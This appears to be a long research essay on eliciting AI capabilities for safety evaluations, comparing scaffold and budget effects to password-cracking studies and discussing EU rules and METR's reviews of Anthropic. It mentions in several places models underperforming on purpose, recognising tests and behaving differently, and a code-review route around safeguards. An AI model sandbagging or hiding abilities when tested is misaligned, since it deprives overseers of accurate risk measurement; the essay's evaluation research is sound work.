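If the adversaries are human, the evaluator only needs to elicit more from the model than they would. A hundred full-time contractors trying to get dangerous help from a model are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try the same. The comparison becomes much harder if the developer publishes the model's weights, because no team can stand in for every researcher who might later improve the model. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as elicitation techniques improve.

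Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder, because comparing the skill of two groups of people does not help. Something in deployment might bring out an ability that no tester found, much as the trigger phrase does in a locked model. A model might also underperform on purpose, which a password-guessing program cannot do.

The difference between eliciting and teaching also matters more here. If fine-tuning teaches a model something new, the score may overstate what the original model could do in deployment. But a new ability is as useful as an old one to an attacker who can fine-tune the model, so an evaluator concerned about such attackers should count both.

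Tests on models built to hide an ability are the best available check on elicitation of the model's own behaviour, but they can cover only abilities that researchers already know how to produce. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that gets better at a job over a month of work, without training designed to teach it to learn over such a long period. If developers could not reliably bring out this ability, they could not build a test model that hides it, so they could not check whether their elicitation methods would find it.

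## Which password findings carry over to AI evaluations, and which fail?

The password studies are a better guide to the direction of AI evaluation errors than to their size. A weak set-up usually makes a model look less capable, just as a weak attack makes passwords look stronger. Results for individual tasks also vary with the set-up, as guess numbers do for individual passwords. The password finding on comparisons between groups carries over less well. Any well-configured attack usually ranks password policies correctly, but evaluators who give every AI model the same small budget can badly misjudge how fast AI is improving.

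| Prediction from password research | Verdict for AI evaluations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak set-ups err towards reassurance | Supported | Better scaffolds and budgets often raise scores a lot |
| 2. The error is larger on harder targets | Partly supported | It grows with difficulty but shrinks again when tasks are nearly impossible |
| 3. Combining different attackers removes much of the error | Partly supported | Combining helps, but by very different amounts |
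| 4. Comparisons between groups survive the error | Contradicted | Newer models gain more from larger budgets, and some rankings change with the scaffold |
| 5. Results for single items do not survive it | Supported | Different scaffolds solve different tasks |
| 6. Adaptation during the attack matters most late | Untested | No study has varied when adaptation happens |

The AI studies had other purposes, so these verdicts are judgments rather than the results of direct tests.

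### Weak set-ups and harder tasks

Prediction 1 is partly true by definition, because no legitimate score can exceed the ceiling. Whether the shortfall is large enough to matter is an empirical question. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses a public ranking of AI systems on 500 software problems. Among models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result is 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 33.6% to 63.4%.

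Those entries came from different teams, which may have used different budgets. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, testing five models with three scaffolds each on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was the standard ReAct loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before acting. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

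| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. ReAct's lower score is probably not due to a smaller budget. Averaged across the models, ReAct made more than three times as many tool calls on these questions as the plan-first scaffold and produced about 65% more output.

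A more elaborate scaffold is not always better, though. Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, well below its scores with the other two. An evaluator therefore cannot judge whether a set-up is weak by how simple it looks.

The gaps also fit prediction 2, because all five are wider on the harder questions. Haiku's increase is too small to mean much, and it reverses when Starace counts the faulty attempts as failures. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap.

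The pattern has a limit, because no set-up helps with a task far beyond the model. Suppose a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by four. A 2% chance of solving a task would become 7.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. A 50% chance would become 80%, a gain of 30 points, while a 95% chance would rise by less than 4. The error in percentage points is therefore largest on tasks of medium difficulty for that model. The same is true of passwords, since default settings crack the weakest ones nearly as well as expert settings do, and even experts cannot crack long random ones.

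This may explain why the gap seems to shrink on some tests and grow on others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on one set of software tasks varied by 20 points between scaffolds. Scores for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by only about 4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The tasks were fairly easy for the newer models, but the survey also lists fewer scaffolds for those models, which tends to narrow the range.

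### Combining set-ups

The minimum guess number came close to the professionals' results because each attack found passwords the others missed. AI evaluators can similarly count a task as solved if any of several set-ups solves it.

| Test | What was combined | Best alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 software problems | Five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o | 147 | 184 |
| 33 hacking challenges | Four scaffolds | 15 | 17 |
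| 157 robot-planning tasks | Ten models | 126 | 142 |

On software tasks, an evaluator who used only the best of the five scaffolds in *ReCreate* (2026) would have missed 37 problems that GPT-4o could solve with one of the others. The hacking results in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) are much less encouraging, because all four scaffolds failed on 16 of the 33 challenges. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task with at least one scaffold, but the gain over a single scaffold was probably modest, because only 56 of the 390 runs failed.

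Most of the benefit of combining attackers can come from the first few. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), the source of the robot-planning results, the best pair of models solved 137 tasks, and adding a third brought the total to 140. The other seven models together added two more. This test combined different models rather than different set-ups of one model, so it shows how attackers can complement each other but not how much of one model's ability an evaluator has missed.

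These comparisons also give the combined scaffolds more attempts than any single set-up. Running the best scaffold five times would probably have solved some extra problems too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points on the ranking of software systems. Some of the apparent benefit of combining scaffolds may therefore come from luck or the extra attempts.

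Password researchers could check their combined attacks against professionals. None of the AI studies covered here compares a pool of scaffolds with a skilled human team trying to get the most out of the same model, so we don't know whether pooling closes most of the gap or a small part of it.

### Results for individual tasks

Two set-ups with similar totals can succeed on different tasks. In *ReCreate*, all five scaffolds solved only 52 of the 184 problems that at least one of them solved (28%). The overlap between password attacks also varies with the type of password. Ur and colleagues compared three attacks at the same number of guesses. Of the passwords that at least one attack found, all three found about three-quarters of the Basic ones but only 6% of the LongBasic ones.

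*Life After Benchmark Saturation* shows that a scaffold can change how a model approaches a task. Claude Opus 4.5 read figures as images 3% of the time with one scaffold and 62% with another. If a task depends on a detail visible only in a figure, that difference can change the result.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same pattern in 29,923 attempts across nine benchmarks. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models. Changing the scaffold could change which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score. If a safety decision depends on one dangerous task, a model's failure with a single scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do it, even when its average score seems stable.

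### Why comparisons between models fail

Prediction 4 comes from studies that used the same attack on several groups of passwords. AI evaluations usually compare models, and each model is part of the attacker, so the closer precedent is the ranking of password attacks, which was much less stable. Earlier researchers had found Markov models well ahead of grammars, and grammars well ahead of John the Ripper. With better configurations, Ur and colleagues found that the Markov model led only slightly at first on typical passwords and that the grammar later overtook it. John the Ripper and Hashcat often did about as well as either.

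Some AI rankings survive a change of scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the order of models stayed roughly the same even when their scores changed. One likely reason is that a scaffold rarely helps a weak model enough to overtake a much stronger one. Models of similar ability are harder to rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied for first place with one scaffold and finished last with another, though with so few tasks, each success is worth almost 7 percentage points.

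Hardy and colleagues measured how closely model rankings match between two scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a scientific-reproduction benchmark. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. For web browsing, the plausible range runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

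Adding more tasks does little to solve this problem. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variation between models that persists whichever scaffold they use, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better. With unlimited tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

If the two kinds of variation are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold but can reach 0.8 with four. On the web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. On the same benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) had reliabilities above 0.93. A ranking can therefore be a good guide to which product works best but not to which model is most capable.

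Token budgets also affect comparisons between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined six models that used an average of about 4,800 to 18,100 tokens per question without a tight limit. As the limit fell, the models that reasoned more briefly tended to lose less accuracy. Accuracy under a tight budget therefore partly reflects how concise a model is.

Prediction 4 fails most clearly on progress over time. Suppose an older model scores 20% on a small budget and 25% on a large one, while a newer model scores 30% and 60%. The newer model ranks first either way, but its lead grows from 10 points to 35. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget likewise made progress look faster. Giving every model the same small budget still understates progress, because it lowers the newer models' scores more.

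### Adaptation late in an attack

The password evidence for prediction 6 is limited. KoreLogic's analyst revised the rules successfully late in the attack but did not try the same revision earlier, so the study cannot show that adaptation helps most when it comes late. Pasquini and colleagues' automated method learned throughout its attacks, and on the Youku passwords it had an early advantage that later disappeared.

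In AI evaluations, the model can adapt during an attempt, and the evaluator can revise the prompts or tools between attempts. No study covered here has varied the timing of either. Large token budgets do produce late successes, but these are weaker evidence of adaptation. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task an expert could finish in an hour, and billions for a task that would take the expert a week. A success after 40 million tokens may therefore come from steady progress through a long task, with no change of approach.

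The AI gains are also gradual, unlike the professionals' sudden jump. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no plateau. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore adds as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, so each extra token adds, on average, a fiftieth as much.

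Starace offers some evidence that the scaffold affects how well a model recovers from mistakes. On the harder questions, attempts that hit a tool error still reached a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct and 57% with the three-role scaffold. Its reviewer may have caught some errors, but Starace did not test that explanation or measure when the recoveries happened.

### Why a factor of 15 does not transfer

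Expert rules raised the share of Complex passwords that Hashcat cracked from about 2% to 30%, a factor of 15. An evaluator who used that factor as a safety margin would treat a score of 5% as 75%. That happens to be close to GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on Meta's buffer overflow tests, which Barnett and Thiergart cite to show how badly evaluators can underestimate a model.

Google's own run with Meta's prompt gave 2% rather than 5%, so even here the factor could be 14 or 36. Other cases differ far more:

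| Case | Weaker set-up | Better set-up | Actual factor | Score that a factor of 15 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, one try | 2% | 71% | 36 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow, one try | 1% | 4% | 4 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software problems | 33.6% | 63.4% | 1.9 | 504% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% | 84% | 1.5 | 840% |

Multiplying by the factor would push any score above 6.7% past 100%. It would leave a score of 0% unchanged, although evaluators may most need a safety margin when a weak set-up has found nothing. The factor would also predict a large gain on a benchmark like HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues found that a much larger token budget barely changed the score.

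Using odds instead of percentages keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%, but it doesn't solve the other problems. Hashcat's improvement multiplied the odds of cracking a password by 21, and the same multiplier would raise an AI score of 5% to about 52%. It would still leave a score of 0% unchanged and predict a gain on a benchmark where scores have levelled off.

Even for passwords, the factor changes with the number of guesses. Comparing the two rule sets at a billion guesses would have given a factor of at most about 1.5, because the expert rules had gained little by then.

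### Searching when each attempt can be checked

Extra search helps in both password guessing and hacking, perhaps because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and loses little if it fails.

Suppose each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of being right. An attacker who can recognise success will find a right answer within $n$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

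If $p$ is 5%, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer. An attacker who can't check the answers has to pick one at random, so the chance of picking a correct one is still 5%.

Many real checks are imperfect. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the attacker stops at the first answer it accepts. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is right is only

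$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p$ and $f$ both at 5%, this is about 51%. The success rate would level off there regardless of the budget, although a better check could raise it.

The password findings about extra search and combined attackers should transfer best to tasks where an AI model can check its attempts easily and reliably. The model must also have some chance of success and new approaches left to try. No study has tested this hypothesis directly.

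| Expected transfer | Example | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Turning a known software flaw into a working exploit | Run it and see whether it works |
| Intermediate | Writing software with incomplete tests | The tests catch some errors |
| Intermediate | Moving through a company network unnoticed | Signs of detection may come late or not at all |
| Weakest | Planning a laboratory procedure without access to a laboratory | No direct check |

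Some existing results fit the idea that larger budgets help more when models can check their answers. AISI found the strongest gains from larger budgets in areas such as hacking, coding and mathematics, where models can often test their work. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, raising the budget added 15.5 points when the evaluator told the models whether each answer was right, but 8.3 points when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues also saw models on HealthBench reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models could run code, they usually kept the right answer once they found it.

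HealthBench also shows that letting models check their answers does not ensure that a larger budget helps much. Even when the models saw their score after each answer, the larger budget added only about half a point. The models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, or the scaffold may have been poorly suited to the task. METR's software tasks are another problem for the hypothesis, because some models gained little beyond 5 million tokens even though they could run their code.

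A better test would use one set of tasks and vary only the accuracy of the check. If the hypothesis is right, a less accurate check should make the curve level off sooner and at a lower score.

### What limits the comparison

Blocki and Liu could bound how well an ideal attacker could guess passwords because they had large random samples of passwords. Evaluators have a few scaffolds, often built by people who know each other's work, rather than a random sample of the ways to elicit a model's abilities. Many of these scaffolds may share the weaknesses of ReAct, which is now a standard design.

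An evaluator can use the results from a few scaffolds to estimate how much another would add. In the hacking study, three of the four main scaffolds each solved one challenge that none of the others did, and the fourth added nothing, for an average of 0.75. If these scaffolds were random draws from all the possible ones, another should add slightly less than one challenge on average. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* reports that a fifth scaffold added one. But this kind of estimate applies only to scaffolds like those already tested. Trying many versions of Meta's bare prompt would not have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do with a debugger.

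The set of elicitation methods also keeps changing. Password attacks improve too, but the ideal attacker's success rate for a fixed set of users and number of guesses depends only on the passwords, so it stays the same. The most a model can do depends on which tools and training methods the evaluator permits, and new ones can raise that limit after the evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart add that a new method might improve many abilities at once. Some developers watch for weaker abilities they expect to appear before dangerous ones. A sudden advance in elicitation could bring out both at the same time, leaving developers no time to respond.

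Unlike a password or a guessing program, a model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Combining set-ups works only if they fail for different reasons, but if a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, every set-up that looks like a test could fail for the same reason. Barnett and Thiergart note that training the model on examples of success may overcome this underperformance for known types of software flaw, but evaluators have no examples of flaws that only the model could discover.

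### When evaluations overstate danger

Evaluations can also overestimate a model's ability, and a set-up that looks better can cause this error. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests AI systems on nine benchmarks, had to discard one scaffold's results on customer-service tasks because some of the worked examples it showed the model overlapped with the test. The team found this leak by using language models to search the records of its runs. An evaluator who kept only the highest score could have mistaken the leak for better elicitation.

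Models may also have seen public test questions in training. The best scores on the easier GAIA questions reached about 85%, and Starace warns that memorised answers may have contributed to them.

Some evaluations give models information that a real attacker would lack. For example, a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback overstates how much it could help someone who can't check its advice.

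Choosing the best of several set-ups creates a smaller upward error. Suppose five set-ups each solve half of 100 tasks on average, and their results vary independently by chance. The best of the five will typically solve about 56, although all five are equally good. The evaluator can correct for this by running the winner again.

An easy test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The newest models scored nearly perfectly on AISI's longest self-contained hacking tasks, which shows that those tasks are now too easy for them, but not how they would do against a defended network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more broadly that exceptional performance on a cognitive task does not establish a complete path to catastrophe, because each later step needs its own evidence.

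Uncertainty about how much a model can do does not show that it is hiding an ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and the test for it never gives a false positive. If the test would detect the ability 80% of the time, a failure by the model lowers the probability to about 17%. If a weak set-up would detect it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 44%. Failure on the weak test provides little reassurance that the model lacks the ability, but it gives the evaluator no reason to raise the estimate above 50%.

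## What should an evaluator do when the ceiling is unknown?

An evaluator can try several set-ups, count a task as solved if any of them solves it, and test with at least as large a budget as a likely attacker could have. These steps move the score closer to the ceiling, but they don't show how far below it the score remains. The evaluator has to choose a safety margin by judgment and test again when better methods appear.

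| Measure | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Count a success with any of several set-ups | Weaknesses that only some set-ups have | Weaknesses that all the set-ups share |
| Report the score at each token budget | Budget error, up to the largest budget tested | Configuration error |
| Check whether the curve has levelled off | Stopping while the score is still rising | Curves that are flat because the set-up is poor |
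| Match a named attacker's skill and money | Testing with fewer resources than the attacker has | Wrong guesses about the attacker |
| Add a safety margin | Some of the remaining shortfall | Doubt about how large the margin should be |
| Retest as methods improve | Gains from new tools and techniques | Harm that occurs before the next test |

### Three set-ups and 20 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 hacking tasks and tries three set-ups, each with the same token budget:

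| Set-up | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 50% |
| B | 1 to 6, 11, 12, 13 | 45% |
| C | 1 to 4, 9, 11, 14, 15 | 40% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 15 | 75% |

The combined score, which works like the minimum guess number for passwords, is 25 percentage points above the best single score. The 95% confidence interval for set-up A runs from about 30% to 70%, so it excludes 75%.

The interval doesn't include the combined score because it only estimates what set-up A would score on many tasks of the same kind, allowing for luck in which 20 the evaluator picked. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 48% and 52%, while the combined score would still be 75%. More tasks would make the evaluator more certain about set-up A, but wouldn't show what the model can do with B or C.

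A budget curve for set-up A would not show it either. If A scored 35% with 5 million tokens and 50% with both 20 million and 40 million, the evaluator might mistake the plateau at 50% for the model's limit.

Some of the 25-point gain may come from having three attempts at each task. The evaluator can check this by running set-up A three times. If those runs solve 12 tasks between them, repetition accounts for two of the five extra tasks, and the variety of set-ups accounts for the other three.

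The combined score is a lower bound on the ceiling. Seven of the 15 solved tasks were solved by only one of the three set-ups, an average of 2.3 per set-up, so a similar fourth set-up might solve about two more. A very different one might solve all five remaining tasks, or none.

Counting any success also gives grading errors more chances to affect the result, so the evaluator needs to check the successes. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge scored 90 of the answers as successes for the attacker, but one of the researchers read all 90 and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often given credit to well-structured refusals.

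A success may also come more from the scaffold than from the model. Riegler and colleagues put a small model inside a system that contained pattern-matching rules, a hand-written collection of exploits and a tool for detecting memory errors. The system found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. An evaluator could see how much a good scaffold contributes by running it with a much weaker model.

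### Choosing an attacker and a margin

AISI describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Suppose set-up C in the 20-task example requires expensive fine-tuning. An amateur could then use only A and B, which together solve 13 tasks, or 65%. The evaluator could report 65% for amateurs and 75% for well-funded groups.

These figures would be too low if the evaluator underestimated what attackers can afford. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. Using an openly available model and 192 graphics processors for seven days, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The run took about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost just under \$100,000 at an assumed \$3 an hour. A criminal gang might be able to pay that, but few evaluators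 could spend as much on every model and type of risk. Redwood Research's distinction also implies that an evaluation that matches human attackers does not cover what a model might do on its own.

A safety margin is meant to cover ability that the tests missed. Suppose a developer believes that a model able to solve 80% of the tasks would need stronger safeguards, and decides to add them at a measured score of 60%. The model scores 50% with set-up A alone, so the developer does nothing, whereas the combined score of 75% would lead the developer to add the safeguards. The margin helps only if testing brings the score within 20 points of the model's true ability.

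Evaluators have no reliable way to calculate the right margin. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. A developer could therefore treat a model as if it had been trained with that much more computing power, but the gain from elicitation varies too much between models and tasks for this to be a dependable rule. A wide margin also has the drawback of restricting some models that pose little danger.

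Retesting can take less work than the first test. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, the evaluator needs to rerun only the five unsolved tasks when a new scaffold appears. A developer that has published a model's weights can still retest the model, but can't withdraw it if the result is alarming.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

The simplest way to forecast the effect of a larger budget is to extend the curve. If the gain per doubling in AISI's earlier example continued, the model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens would succeed about 53% of the time with 1 billion. The forecast would be too high if the curve levelled off before 1 billion tokens, and too low if someone found a better scaffold.

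To forecast how a model will do over repeated attempts, an evaluator has to estimate its chance of success on each task separately, not just the average. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks on its first try. If it has a 20% chance on every task, ten independent tries would solve about 89% of them. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten tries would still solve only 20%.

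*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to predict rare harmful answers. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts without seeing a harmful answer, then release it to users who send billions. Even a prompt that usually produces a refusal may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured this probability, $p$, for each test prompt and used the highest values to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

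They first convert each probability to a score, which rises as $p$ rises:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest-scoring test prompts, then extend the line to a larger $n$. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives this line.

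In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have at least a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the single worst has a 1.8% chance. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Score $\psi$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | −2.08 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | −1.39 | Test |
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.69 | Forecast |
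| 100,000 | 37% | 0.00 | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Every test prompt has less than a 2% chance of producing harm, but the developer should expect one prompt in 100,000 to produce it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of eliciting the information with any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, which matter most because they give developers false reassurance, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of the most dangerous ones.

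The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 when averaged on a logarithmic scale, which is a larger error than the 72% figure suggests, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key word. The method was right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing that word.

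The method depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. Jones and colleagues generated both sets in the same way and acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. A new scaffold also breaks the assumption, because a forecast from one set-up covers only further attempts with that set-up.

The straight line may also bend further out, because Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts a day. They also didn't try the method on long tasks such as hacking. The method could still help evaluators decide where to spend money. When the researchers used it to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating attacks, they chose the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice mattered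 most. Always choosing the model that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

### What guidance and rules ask for

Researchers following AISI's elicitation checklist set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They also look for severe failures in the set-up and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed experiments too, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so a researcher could follow every step and still miss a better scaffold.

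*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators similar advice on behalf of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, keeping the rest for the final score, and recording every setting tried and discarded. Otherwise, evaluators may tune a set-up to the quirks of particular tasks and overstate the model's ability.

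That split is hard to apply to small tests. An evaluator with 20 tasks would keep four to six for the final score. If the model solved three out of five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 88%. Dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks because each one is expensive to build, so setting some aside to avoid the bias from tuning on scored tasks can make the sampling error much larger.

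The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. They include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts.

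"State of the art" sets a standard relative to current practice. If every developer uses scaffolds with the same weakness, they can all meet that standard and still underestimate their models. The code is voluntary, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules. It can request information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability.

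Companies' safety frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company tests its models badly.

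All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The reviewers want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. But an outsider can't judge whether a margin is wide enough if the company hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to \$1 million for each time they violate their own. A company that promises only to "consider" pausing development is unlikely to violate that promise. The law may therefore give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

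### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes is unlikely. Its first main claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being caught. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

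Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

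A safety argument that relies on models' limited ability is especially vulnerable to under-elicitation, because it weakens if the models can do more than the tests found. Such a limit can be hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper bound quickly by giving Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread complex instructions and chose poor measures of success.

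The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, and the extra access had not settled whether they had.

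### Who should bear the remaining uncertainty?

If developers may release a model whenever tests find no danger, the public bears the risk that the tests missed something. Requiring developers to show that the model is safe before release instead subjects them and their customers to delays and restrictions that may prove unnecessary. The EU code is closer to the second approach because it makes developers responsible for minimising under-elicitation.

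When nobody has agreed how to measure a model's danger, customers can lose access to the model while the danger is disputed. This happened in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the cause to be a method of bypassing the models' safeguards by asking them to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

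Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. In their hacking experiment, that was the person who built the scaffold, since the model could do little without the scaffold. They point out that EU law has no clear category for such a builder.

This would help with companies that sell AI hacking tools, but a criminal who builds a scaffold won't submit it for assessment. Outside builders also can't usually fine-tune a company's most capable models or turn off their safeguards, so they can't measure everything a well-resourced attacker might achieve with stolen weights. Only the developer can run those tests before release. It therefore makes sense to make developers responsible for estimating what attackers' scaffolds could do, and commercial scaffold builders responsible for their own products.

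In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that developers or auditors can settle in private whether AI systems might escape human control. There are no agreed methods for measuring this, so an auditor has no established standard to check a company against. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can challenge it and standards can develop.

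Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold some of that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster AI development is dangerous. But METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't form their own and have to trust METR's, which is a weak basis for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

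### How much testing is enough?

Larger tests soon become expensive. AISI's average cost for hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens is about \$10 per attempt. At that rate, running 20 tasks with three set-ups and five attempts each would cost about \$3,000. With a limit of 1 billion tokens per attempt, the same test could cost \$60,000 if the models used the same share of the limit.

The International Network says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. Outside evaluators often have little money, so a rule requiring the largest possible test could leave only the developers able to run it. The public would then get a more thorough test but lose an independent check.

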